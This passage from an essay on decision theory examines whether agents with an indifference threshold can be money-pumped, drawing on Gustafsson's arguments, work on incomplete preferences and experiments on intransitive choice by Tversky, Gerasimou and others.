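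An agent may lose very little by using a rough rule. In the sampling example with c = 0.0001, the best number of samples per option was about 350, which gives a combined loss of about 0.14 from sampling and mistakes. Taking twice as many samples, or half as many, raises that loss by only about a quarter. So finding the exact optimum is worth at most about 0.035 to an agent whose first guess is within a factor of two, much less than the 0.5 at stake in the original choice. If the value of deliberation shrinks this much with each further level, the agent can stop after one or two levels without losing much.

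For this to work, the agent needs a reasonable first guess, which depends on knowing roughly how noisy its samples are, how far apart options tend to be, and how valuable its time is. Evolution, training or a designer can supply the guess by fixing a budget in advance, which gives the agent a stable threshold it never had to choose. But a budget that suits gaps of around 1 may be far too small in an environment with the same noise and gaps, where each gap matters a thousand times over many repeated choices. An agent can avoid this by adjusting its budget to the stakes, but its threshold then changes from one choice to the next, so the single constant k of threshold expected utility no longer describes it.

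## Exploitation arguments: whether trades can make a threshold agent lose

An agent that can't notice small differences may lose only a little in one trade, but over many trades the losses can add up. The best-known argument of this kind uses a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off than at the start. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms this way, though he grants that his argument for continuity is not quite a money pump.

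His book opens with a job candidate in 1955 who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. The dean's scheme works because the candidate's strict preferences form a cycle. A threshold agent's strict preferences never do, so an exploiter has to rely on its indifference.

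### A pump for a threshold agent

Suppose A, B and C are worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0 to an agent with a threshold of 1. The agent starts with A, and an exploiter offers three trades.

| Trade | Change in utility | The agent's preference |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | −0.6 | Indifferent |
| B for C | −0.6 | Indifferent |
| C for A, with a fee of 0.1 | +1.1 | Strictly prefers the trade |

If the agent accepts all three, it has A again but is 0.1 poorer. Any fee below 0.2 works, because the agent strictly prefers the last trade as long as it gains more than 1.

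The agent could refuse either of the first two trades without being inconsistent, so this is not a forcing money pump, in which the agent strictly prefers every trade and cannot decline. To make it forcing, the exploiter would have to add a bonus to B. For the agent to strictly prefer B with the bonus to A, the two together must be worth more than 2.2, so the bonus must exceed 1.6. The swap from B to C needs another bonus of more than 1.6. The exploiter would pay over 3.2 in bonuses to collect a fee of less than 0.2.

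Every trade that a threshold agent strictly prefers raises its utility by more than k, so after n such trades it is better off by more than nk. No series of these trades, however long or clever, can leave the agent worse off than when it started.

Even the non-forcing pump is a poor way to exploit this agent, and the downward swaps alone are a greater threat. If the exploiter values the goods as the agent does, it should stop after the second trade, when it has A and the agent has C. It is then ahead by 1.2, and the third trade would give back 1.1 of that. The full cycle also takes many rounds to produce a loss the agent recognizes. The agent doesn't notice the difference between A and A less 0.1, and it strictly prefers its original position only after eleven rounds, when the fees reach 1.1.

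### Slow decline

Suppose the agent starts with an option worth 10 and accepts ten swaps, each for something worth 0.9 less than what it has. It ends with an option worth 1, even though it never strictly preferred what it gave up to what it received.

Threshold expected utility does not specify what the agent does when it is indifferent, so the loss depends on how it chooses in those cases. An agent that tosses a coin over each swap loses 4.5 on average. An agent that refuses every swap loses nothing, but it also refuses ten swaps that would each gain 0.9, so it stays at 10 when it could have reached 19.

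*Why Not Subagents?*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, describes such an agent, which keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom. Wentworth had once argued that nothing was wrong with these preferences, but in the post he and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy. Refusing ten gains of 0.9 is dominated in this sense, because accepting them all would take the agent from 10 to 19, and it strictly prefers 19.

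An agent can limit its total loss to at most k by remembering its starting option and refusing anything strictly worse than it. In the series of ten downward swaps, it accepts the first, which takes it to 9.1, but refuses the second because 8.2 is noticeably worse than 10. It can still accept all ten upward swaps. This policy requires the agent to store one option and make one extra comparison for each offer.

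The protection weakens if the agent resets its reference point. If, after five offers, it replaces its starting option as its reference point with whatever it then holds, it loses 0.9 in each half of the series, or 1.8 in all. If it resets after every swap, it loses the full 9. An agent that resets once a day can lose up to k every day.

Never resetting the reference point has a drawback too, because an agent that has climbed from 10 to 19 could slide back to 9 without accepting anything strictly worse than its first option. If it instead updates its reference point whenever it gets something strictly better, it can fall at most 2k below its highest position. Remembering every option it has held reduces that limit to k but takes more memory and more comparisons.

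The agent could also use the trace. It can discover that 10 is better than 9.1 if it has a third option worth at least 8.1 but less than 9, which it finds noticeably worse than 10 but not noticeably worse than 9.1. Gustafsson uses the same kind of comparison to distinguish cups of coffee that taste alike. An agent that always had a suitable third option could refuse every loss and accept every gain. But each swap may require a new third option, and the comparisons must be exact.

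### Looking ahead

According to Gustafsson, a money pump is evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Otherwise, the agent may lose only because the exploiter knows more.

The job candidate can avoid the dean's original scheme by looking ahead. The candidate would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would lead to paying to get A back. The candidate prefers C to that, so makes the first trade and stops. This method of predicting later choices first and working back to the present is called backward induction.

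Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump defeats this defence by changing the order of the offers. The candidate starts with A and can trade it first for A less a fee, then, if they refuse, for B, and finally for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. The candidate would accept C at the last offer, so they would accept B at the second to avoid ending up with C. They foresee this and pay the fee at the first offer, because A less the fee is better than B. They could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

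A threshold agent that looks ahead can still lose through a series of small trades. If it sees all ten downward swaps in advance, it won't plan to accept them all, because it strictly prefers 10 to 1. But it is indifferent between refusing every swap and accepting only the first. If it accepts the first, it has 9.1 and faces nine more offers, and it is again indifferent between refusing them all and accepting only the next. If it makes a new plan after every trade, it may accept all ten.

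To benefit from foresight, the agent needs a rule for predicted ties. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes precautionary backward induction, under which the agent rejects a choice that could turn out strictly worse than the alternative but could not turn out strictly better.

Under this rule, the agent may accept or refuse the tenth swap. At the ninth, accepting could leave it 1.8 lower by the end, while refusing could leave it where it is. No outcome that could follow refusing is noticeably worse than any that could follow accepting, so it refuses. The same reasoning applies at every earlier offer, so the agent loses at most 0.9. If each swap improves the agent's position instead of worsening it, the rule requires it to accept the first nine.

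| What the agent does when indifferent | Ten swaps down | Ten swaps up | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | −9 | +9 | Nothing extra |
| Tosses a coin | −4.5 on average | +4.5 on average | Nothing extra |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | Nothing extra |
| Accepts unless the starting option was strictly better | −0.9 | +9 | Memory of one option |
| Uses precautionary backward induction | 0 or −0.9 | +8.1 or +9 | Knowledge of all ten offers |
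| Uses the trace | 0 | +9 | Suitable third options and exact comparisons |

Remembering the starting option is the easiest of the good policies to follow, since it requires no knowledge of the future. Backward induction requires a known last offer, which real trading seldom has.

### Arguments for transitive indifference

The classic money pump requires a cycle of strict preferences. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that it does not show that rational preferences must be transitive, because transitivity can fail without such a cycle. Gustafsson tries to fill this gap by deriving a strict cycle from the pattern A ≻ C, A ~ B and B ~ C, then applying the Upfront Money Pump to that cycle.

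His first method breaks the ties with what he calls sourings. A souring of an option is the same option made worse in some respect, for example by a small fee. The method makes two assumptions:

- If X ≻ Y, then some souring of X is strictly worse than X but still strictly better than Y.
- If X ~ Y, then X is strictly better than any souring of Y that is strictly worse than Y.

The first assumption already rules out the threshold agent in the example. A soured A would have to be more than 1 below A and more than 1 above C, but A and C are only 1.2 apart. More generally, if A ≻ A⁻ ≻ C, where A⁻ is the soured A, then the agent cannot be indifferent both between A and B and between B and C, for the same reason as in the proof of Fishburn's theorem. So no semiorder with intransitive indifference satisfies the assumption.

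Gustafsson defends the assumption by arguing that anyone who prefers A to C must prefer it by some margin, and should therefore be willing to give up something for it. The threshold agent would give up 0.1 to have A instead of C, but it does not notice the 0.1 when comparing A with A less 0.1. His defence therefore supports only half of the assumption, which also requires the agent to prefer A to A less 0.1.

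He concedes that the second assumption is part of what he is trying to prove, since it is a special case of transitivity. His other method avoids that assumption by using gambles on three events, which we can take to be equally likely.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | C | B |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | C |

This method uses a dominance principle. If one gamble is at least as good as another in every event and strictly better in at least one, a rational agent strictly prefers it. Gamble 1 gives A where Gamble 2 gives C in the first event, and the agent is indifferent between their prizes in the other events. The principle therefore requires the agent to prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and, by the same reasoning, Gamble 2 to Gamble 3 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1.

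Gustafsson argues that this principle doesn't beg the question, because the usual counterexamples to transitivity are not counterexamples to dominance. But a threshold agent is a counterexample to both. Gambles 1 and 2 have the same expected utility, 0.6. Gamble 1 is better by 1.2 in the first event and worse by 0.6 in each of the other two. Under the principle, the gain counts and the two losses don't, because the agent would not notice either loss by itself.

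All three gambles are the same lottery, with a one-third chance of each prize. Dominance would require this agent to strictly prefer that lottery to itself, so anyone who accepts dominance can reject intransitive indifference without mentioning trades. But those who think it reasonable to ignore small differences should reject dominance in this form, and the money pump cannot start without it.

Gustafsson also argues, from weaker assumptions, that strict preference must be transitive. A threshold agent's strict preferences are already transitive, and he notes that this argument cannot be extended to intransitive indifference.

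### When the agent notices the fee

Many real agents are harder to defend because they overlook small differences between goods but notice an explicit price. Suppose an agent has a threshold of 1 when it compares different goods, but always prefers a good to the same good with a penny less. If a penny is worth 0.01, the agent strictly prefers A to A less a penny, and A less a penny to A less two pence, yet it is indifferent between B and each of the three. This violates semitransitivity, so no constant threshold describes the agent. As with incomparability, slightly improving one of two goods need not make the agent prefer it to the other.

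Gustafsson designed the Precaution Money Pump for incomparable options, but he argues that a version of it works on this kind of indifference too. The agent starts with A and gets up to four offers to exchange it. Accepting any offer ends the series. The offers are:

1. A less a penny
2. A less two pence
3. B
4. B less a penny

At the fourth offer, the agent has no preference between A and B less a penny, so it might take either. At the third offer, refusing B could therefore leave it with B less a penny, which is strictly worse, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. Precaution therefore requires it to accept B. At the second offer, the agent is effectively choosing between A less two pence and B, so again it might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with A less two pence and could not lead to anything it prefers to A less a penny. So it accepts the first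 offer and pays a penny for something it already had.

Gustafsson calls this a forcing pump because, on his view, rationality requires the agent to go along with it. This use of "forcing" is broader than the one above, since the agent strictly prefers A to what it accepts when it compares the two directly.

An agent with a single constant threshold avoids this trap because it doesn't notice the pennies. More generally, suppose it faces a finite series of offers, keeps A if it refuses them all, and ends the series by accepting any of them. Working backwards shows that precaution never permits it to accept an offer worth less than A by more than k. Any offer that precaution requires it to accept is worth more than A, because the offer must beat some possible result of refusing by more than k. The agent might still choose to accept a loss of up to k.

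For agents that do notice the fee, the argument depends on precaution. Gustafsson defends precaution with a simpler case, in which someone trades A for B and then B for A less a penny. Together, the trades are irrational. He argues that the second trade cannot be at fault, because by then A is no longer available and the person has no preference between the remaining options, so the fault must lie in the first trade. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person later does, so the first trade is irrational even if the second never takes place.

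One objection is that an agent may know how it will break future ties. If it is certain that it would keep A at the fourth offer, it can refuse every offer without risk. Gustafsson replies that the agent would still be rationally permitted to take B less a penny, and that his argument requires no assumptions about the agent's beliefs.

Gustafsson considers six ways an agent might stick to a plan, and rejects them all. The most relevant is the Conservative Approach, under which an agent should follow its plan unless it strictly prefers to deviate. He admits that this approach would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required agents to follow it. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan when one doesn't prefer the planned option.

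This reply is stronger as an argument about what rationality permits than as a prediction of what an agent will do. An agent that reliably follows its plan when indifferent will keep A, whether or not rationality requires it to. The agent only needs to predict correctly that it won't deviate, which it can do without regarding deviation as irrational.

### Never accepting less than one turned down

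*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns this habit into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent chooses a plan that is acceptable given its current options and was not strictly worse than another such plan available earlier. The post is about preferences with gaps, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI agents that accept shutdown relies on.

In ordinary trading, the agent only needs to refuse any option strictly worse than one it has already turned down, including options it has traded away. This rule never forces it to act against a strict preference. Suppose the agent has Y, and the rule forbids it to take Z because it once turned down X and X ≻ Z. If Z ≻ Y as well, then X ≻ Y by the transitivity of strict preference, so the rule would have forbidden it to take Y.

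*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit either. The post proves that the rule gives both protections when the agent knows which choices it will face. The results also cover uncertainty, but for agents that simply follow the plan they currently favour, the chance of an event must not depend on what they intend to do afterwards.

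These theorems assume that if a chain of weak preferences leads from C to A, the agent does not strictly prefer A to C. A threshold agent violates this assumption if its ties count as indifference, because it can have C ≽ B ≽ A and A ≻ C. Recording the ties as gaps removes these weak preferences without changing the strict ones, so the theorems apply and guarantee that the agent will not end up strictly worse off than it could have been. With a constant threshold, it therefore loses at most k. Remembering the starting option gives the same limit.

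Gustafsson objects to such rules because a rejected option is a sunk cost, so once A is gone, it should not affect the choice between B and C. This is a serious challenge for an agent with incomparable options, but a threshold agent has a good answer. If it strictly prefers A to C but is indifferent between A and B, then C must be further below A than B is, so B is better than C. The agent would have the same reason to keep B if it had never owned A and had only compared B and C with it.

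A different worry is that an agent following the rule for long enough will behave as if it had complete preferences. The post calls this trammelling and argues that it is limited. If no new options appear, the choice among the agent's initially acceptable options remains arbitrary. If new options do appear, some choices may become fixed. The post divides all options into classes that the agent can compare within but not across. It proves that the agent can still choose at least one option from each class, and that the choice among these options is arbitrary.

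A commenter on the post objects that this removes the problem only by definition. The commenter argues that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, so the trammelling happens immediately. The reply defends the focus on what was permissible at the start, because that shows whether the agent has a gap. Both descriptions can be correct. An observer who sees only one series of choices may find a complete ranking that fits them all, even though the same agent might have chosen differently in another run.

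### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a harder case in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel. Each week he may stay where he is or go up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never go back down. Each step seems worth taking, since he gains the money and feels no worse. But at the highest settings he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

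This resembles the slow decline, except that the self-torturer strictly prefers each step. The preferences differ because he ignores small differences in pain before adding gains and losses, while the agent in the slow decline adds first. Suppose each step gains him 0.3 in money and loses him 0.5 through pain. An agent that adds first finds a net loss of 0.2, which is below a threshold of 1, so it is indifferent. An agent that first ignores any difference in pain of up to 1 counts only the gain in money, so it strictly prefers to take the step.

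After three steps, the second agent has gained 0.9 in money and lost 1.5 through pain. It now notices the pain and strictly prefers setting 0 without the money to setting 3 with it, so its strict preferences form a cycle. If the device allowed a return to 0, an exploiter could pay the agent to go up three settings, then charge it the 0.9 plus almost 0.6 more to go back. The agent would strictly prefer each trade when it was offered. The guarantee that a series of strictly preferred trades cannot leave a threshold agent worse off therefore holds only if the agent has one threshold, applied to total utility.

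Quinn proposed that the man choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. When he gets there, he will strictly prefer to go up once more, so he has to resist that preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because whatever reason the man had for the plan no longer outweighs his current preference. A threshold agent facing a slow decline has an easier task, since it can stop at any point without acting against a strict preference.

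If the self-torturer compares two neighbouring settings with a third, they might also learn that a single step adds a little pain, but the comparison would not show whether $10,000 makes up for it.

### From rationality to behaviour

Money-pump arguments draw conclusions about rationality from assumptions about trades and foresight. Gustafsson assumes, for example, that if a set of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how often people encounter money pumps, and he states that he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

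Gustafsson accepts an empirical finding that people do not let themselves be money-pumped continuously. He does not think this threatens the money-pump argument, because people who change their preferences to stop losing money seem to have learned its lesson.

He also considers whether completeness is too demanding for limited minds, which cannot rank every pair of options in advance. He answers that a mind needs only a method for ranking options when it compares them, just as a calculator needs a method for adding instead of a stored list of sums. This addresses the objection about storage, but it doesn't help an agent whose method is slow, like the one in the earlier sampling example.

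An agent's behavior depends on what offers it faces and what it does when indifferent, and so does the value of a safeguard. If an agent would otherwise accept every tie, remembering its starting option saves it 8.1 units of utility when it meets the series of ten downward swaps. If storing and checking that option lowers utility by 0.001 per trade, and the agent meets no other harmful series, the safeguard is worthwhile only if such a series begins more than once in every 8,100 trades. A broker surrounded by people looking for an advantage might well meet the series that often, but an agent that trades at random with indifferent strangers might not, because its unnoticed gains and losses would tend to cancel out.

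## Experiments with people: evidence on indifference and transitivity

Most choice experiments make people pick one of two options and don't let them answer "no preference". Suppose the agent from earlier sections, with a threshold of 1 and utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 for A, B and C, took part in one and tossed a coin whenever it was indifferent. It would always pick A over C, but its other two answers would be random. Three times out of four, its answers would form a consistent ranking. The rest of the time, it would pick B over A, C over B and A over C, which looks like a cycle of strict preferences. In either case, an experimenter couldn't tell from the answers that the agent's indifference is intransitive.

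To detect indifference, researchers can add a "no preference" button, but an indifferent person loses nothing by picking an option anyway, and a bored person can press the button to finish sooner. Researchers can also repeat the question, since someone who picks A in half the trials probably doesn't care much between A and B. But a careless person, or one whose tastes change from day to day, might also pick A half the time. Other designs let people choose several options from a menu, or charge them for changing or postponing a choice.

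### Choosing more than one option

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) gave 138 people choices among six bundles of gift cards, each worth £20. Everyone saw all 50 possible menus of two, three or four bundles and could choose as many bundles from each menu as they liked. At the end, one menu was drawn at random for payment. Anyone who had chosen everything on it got a random bundle. Everyone else picked one bundle, and lost part of a cash payment if they hadn't chosen that bundle before.

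Choosing a whole menu was therefore safe only for someone indifferent among all its items. Participants chose both bundles in 16 per cent of the two-item menus, and 71 per cent of participants chose a whole menu at least once.

Gerasimou measured each person's consistency by counting the fewest choices that had to be deleted for the rest to fit a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed. The average was about 11 out of 50. In 10,000 simulations of people choosing at random, the lowest count was 25. Gerasimou classed the 100 people whose choices required at most 15 deletions as approximate utility maximisers. For 83 per cent of them, the best-fitting rankings contained at least one tie.

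Indifference therefore seems to be common, but the experiment reveals little about whether it is transitive. If someone's indifference is intransitive among only three bundles, a few deletions might make their choices consistent, and they would then count as a utility maximiser.

Choices from the larger menus also imply more indifference than choices from pairs. If people are indifferent in 16 per cent of pairs, a three-item menu should contain 0.49 indifferent pairs on average. But people chose two of the three items 47 per cent of the time, which implies at least one indifferent pair, and all three items 7 per cent of the time, which implies three. That gives an average of at least 0.67 indifferent pairs per menu.

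The payment rules may explain the gap. Someone who chose both items in a pair let a random draw decide between them, so an indifferent person had no positive reason to do it. But someone who chose two of three items could take the better one at the end and keep all the cash, so listing both was a free way to postpone the decision. The design strictly discourages people from listing inferior options only when they choose the whole menu, although Gerasimou claims that it does so in general.

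### Tversky's gambles

In the best-known experiment on transitivity, Tversky (1969, *Intransitivity of Preferences*) looked for people whose majority choices form a cycle, which is a stronger failure than intransitive indifference. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
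| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed each chance of winning as the black part of a disc, with no numbers, so the prizes were easier to compare than the chances. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose e. These people would be following a lexicographic semiorder, the rule that produced a cycle among jobs in the section on limited computation.

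He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. They could not report indifference. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

Six of the eight subjects had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them a statistical test rejected transitive majorities at the 5 per cent level. The first subject chose the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between each pair of neighbours, yet chose e over a in 85 per cent of choices between those two. Another subject described choosing almost exactly as Tversky had predicted, but was unsure whether this could lead to intransitivity.

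Because Tversky selected people who were likely to show cycles, the experiment does not measure how common cycles are, and he did not claim otherwise. A further test with 36 unselected students is more informative about thresholds. With the original spacing, thirteen met his selection criterion, which was to choose the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but e over a. Only six did when he doubled the differences in probability, and eight did when he instead shrank the differences between prizes. Someone choosing by coin toss would meet the criterion 5 times in 32, so chance alone would produce about five or six out of 36, and only the result with the original spacing was clearly higher.

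When people are forced to choose, an ordinary threshold agent with a tie-breaking habit could produce the same majorities as an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose someone compares expected values, misses differences of up to 35 cents, and takes the bigger prize whenever they notice no difference. They would choose a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a. But their only strict preference is for e over a, and the other four choices come from how they break ties.

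### Cycles or changing tastes?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, question whether a cycle in majority choices is evidence of intransitive preferences. In their example, a student meets his adviser at the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. She picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught. Because she teaches in a different building on each of three days, she ranks the places A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on the third. Her preferences are transitive each day, but her choices form a cycle when added up over the three days, which leads the student to suspect that she is irrational.

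They therefore propose a different test. Write P(x, y) for the chance that someone chooses x over y. If the person always has some transitive ranking, which may change from one choice to the next, then whenever x ranks above y and y above z, x also ranks above z. The first two rankings must hold together at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1 of the time, so

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 70 per cent. These majorities are transitive, but the left side is 1.1, which no mixture of transitive rankings can produce.

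Tversky's first subject chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent, and a over e 15 per cent. Adding the first two proportions and subtracting the third gives 1.15, which is above the triangle inequality's limit of 1. But with 20 choices per pair, the standard error is about 0.17, so these three gambles alone are not enough to establish a violation. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities on many sets of human and animal data, some from experiments designed to produce cycles. They found violations about as often as the test's 5 per cent error rate would produce by chance.

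This weakens the case for cyclic preferences but is not evidence against intransitive indifference. The agent at the start of this section, which always picks A over C and tosses a coin for the other two pairs, passes the test. Someone who switches at random between the rankings B, A, C and A, C, B would choose in the same proportions, so the proportions cannot be used to distinguish a stable agent with intransitive indifference from one whose transitive tastes keep changing.

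Looking at whole sets of answers might distinguish them. The adviser's answers never form a cycle if she answers all three questions on the same day, but they form one a third of the time if her location changes at random before each question. The proportions for each pair are the same in both cases. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a comment on the paper, Birnbaum (2011) contrasts the paper's method with a rival one and notes that the paper's method assumes people sample afresh from the mixture on each choice. *Risky decision making*, a later test of transitivity, agrees that the earlier evidence for intransitive preferences was not decisive, because mixtures of transitive preferences could explain it, with or without response errors.

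Cycles may still be real in special cases. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, which shows that "likely to pay more than" need not be transitive. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first pays more than the second five times in nine, the second pays more than the third equally often, and so does the third compared with the first. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern over lotteries of this sort, even after they considered explanations based on noisy transitive choice. But a person who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle even with perfect discrimination, so these cycles are not evidence of a threshold.

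### Seventy-five decisions with indifference allowed

In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024, revised December 2025), Dohmen and Gerasimou looked for indifference in repeated choices between lotteries. Their December 2024 draft, *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, describes the experiment in detail. In St Andrews and Bonn, 308 people saw each of 15 menus of two to four lotteries five times, with no feedback between choices. One of the 75 decisions counted for payment. People could also answer "I'm not choosing now" on any menu, but if that decision counted for payment, they then had to choose and lost 0.5 pounds or euros.

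Dohmen and Gerasimou inferred indifference from people's choices, not from their statements. They merged each person's five choices from the same menu, so if someone chose one lottery three times and another twice, both counted as chosen and therefore as equally good. The researchers then checked whether the merged choices fitted a single complete and transitive ranking, and whether that ranking also met their tests of expected utility.

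| People who fitted the model in all 75 decisions | Without indifference | With indifference allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 34 (11%) | 80 (26%) |
| Expected-utility maximisation | 32 (10%) | 53 (17%) |

Allowing indifference more than doubled the number of utility maximisers. The test requires an exact fit, without deleting any data, so it's impressive that a quarter of people passed. The other three quarters failed even though indifference could explain some of their changes of mind.

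The model allows only transitive indifference, so a threshold agent can fail the transitivity test. Merged choices that show A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C count as a violation. Only 156 of the 308 people passed (51 per cent, not the 49 per cent given in the draft's table). None of the others had a strict cycle, in which they chose A over B, B over C and C over A every time.

Nearly half of the sample therefore had intransitive merged choices without strict cycles. We would expect this if many people had thresholds, but also if people made occasional mistakes. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". The table below gives the chance that merging five choices makes two options look equally good.

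| Chance of choosing the better option each time | Chance that five choices include both options |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 69% | 84% |
| 83% | 61% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 5% |

Someone with a strict ranking of three lotteries might pick the wrong one 5 per cent of the time. After merging, their choices would violate transitivity about a quarter of the time, and about 12 per cent of the time they would show intransitive indifference, with two ties and one strict preference. The experiment tested five sets of three lotteries, so each person had several chances to fail. Occasional mistakes could therefore account for much of what looks like intransitive indifference.

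Choices also became more consistent during the experiment. When each round of 15 menus is analysed separately, the share of people whose choices fitted utility maximisation without indifference rose from 34 per cent in the first round to 57.5 per cent in the last, and the share whose choices fitted expected utility rose from 24 to 40 per cent. The share who violated transitivity fell from 25 to 12 per cent, although people were deciding more than twice as fast by the end. If a fixed inability to see differences had caused the early violations, they should have continued. But people might also have got into the habit of breaking each tie the same way, which would make their choices consistent without giving them a strict preference.

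Some people chose one lottery from a pair in the first round and the other in the last round. At the end, the experimenters asked them which they now preferred. They picked the lottery they had chosen in the last round 71 per cent of the time, and answered "I don't know" only 3.5 per cent of the time. Most of them apparently did not consider themselves undecided.

### A threshold test hidden in the lotteries

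Three of the lotteries happen to suit a test for thresholds. All three have an average prize of 12.

| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | Chance of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Middle | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Risky | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The middle lottery is a mixture of two thirds safe and one third risky. For anyone with a linear utility over lotteries, the utility gap between safe and middle is therefore one third of the gap between safe and risky, and the gap between middle and risky is two thirds of it. A person whose indifference threshold lies between two thirds of the full gap and the whole of it will be indifferent between the middle lottery and each of the others, but not between safe and risky.

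Violations of transitivity were most common among these three lotteries, occurring in 136 of 1,540 rounds. Dohmen and Gerasimou find this puzzling, since anyone who consistently dislikes risk should choose the safer lottery each time. They suggest that some people are risk-neutral, and so indifferent among all three. An indifference threshold would also explain the violations, but unless it covered all three lotteries, people should change their minds less often about safe and risky, where the gap is largest. Between the first and last rounds, 72 people switched their choice between safe and middle, 75 between middle and risky, and 69 between safe and risky. These counts are nearly equal, so risk neutrality, or a threshold that covers all three lotteries, fits better than intransitive indifference.

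The experiment also tested independence. One menu contained two lotteries with an average prize of 12, and another contained the same two with every chance of winning halved. Halving the chances halves the gap in expected utility, which can turn a threshold agent's strict preference into indifference. In the merged choices, 37 per cent of people violated independence. People postponed their choice 192 times on the halved menu and 59 times on the original.

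The extra postponements are consistent with a smaller gap, but the halved menu also had lower stakes and awkward probabilities such as 62.5 and 17.5 per cent. Moreover, someone who merely sees no difference between two lotteries has no reason to pay a fee to postpone the choice. The expected fee was less than a penny, because only one decision in 75 counted, so it could still have been worth risking for someone who found the choice hard or wanted to avoid thinking about it.

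### Expected utility with noise

The economist John Hey argued in 1995 that expected utility plus noise explains experimental choices better than more complicated theories do, provided one specifies the noise properly. In 1998, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden tested a common version in which the chance of choosing one lottery over another depends only on the difference in their expected utilities. As in the section on limited computation, this version implies that when both lotteries are mixed with a third, the chance of choosing one over the other doesn't depend on which third lottery is used. Ryan (2018) reports in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* that Loomes and Sugden's data strongly contradict this implication.

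Their result also counts against threshold expected utility if the agent tosses a coin when indifferent. Such an agent's choices, too, depend only on the difference in expected utility, because it picks the lottery with the higher expected utility when the difference exceeds k and tosses a coin otherwise. A constant threshold could fit the data only if people broke ties by some other feature of the lotteries, such as the size of the top prize.

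Ryan points out that the test rejects a combination of two assumptions, linear utility and noise that depends only on utility differences, without showing which is wrong. He replaces the rejected condition with two weaker ones:

- If people usually choose an even mixture of p and r over an even mixture of q and r, they must also usually choose p over an even mixture of p and q, and that mixture over q.
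- The chance of choosing p over a mixture of p and q must equal the chance of choosing the reverse mixture over q. For example, choosing p over a mixture of 75 per cent p and 25 per cent q must be as likely as choosing a mixture of 25 per cent p and 75 per cent q over q.

If an experiment rejected the first condition but not the second, the false assumption would be linear utility. A threshold agent that tosses coins satisfies both conditions, so rejecting either would also rule out that agent.

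Strong stochastic transitivity, introduced in the section on limited computation, separates the coin-tossing agent from one with smooth noise. The condition holds whenever any increase in the gap between two options makes the better one more likely to be chosen. The coin-tossing agent violates it because it chooses C over B half the time and B over A half the time, but never C over A. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, only half of the people satisfied the condition. But each person made five choices per pair, so many people with smooth noise would fail it by chance.

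### Telling a threshold from noise

Random utility models usually imply that exact ties never occur, whereas semiorders allow a broad band of indifference. Smith, in *The random thickness of indifference*, calls these thin and thick indifference. To test for a thick band, an experimenter could repeatedly offer someone a choice between a safe lottery and a mixture of that lottery with a risky one, raising the risky share from zero. A person who has a fixed threshold and chooses at random when indifferent would pick the safe lottery half the time until the difference exceeded the threshold, and always after that. If the person's choices had smooth noise instead, the percentage of safe choices would rise as soon as the risky share did.

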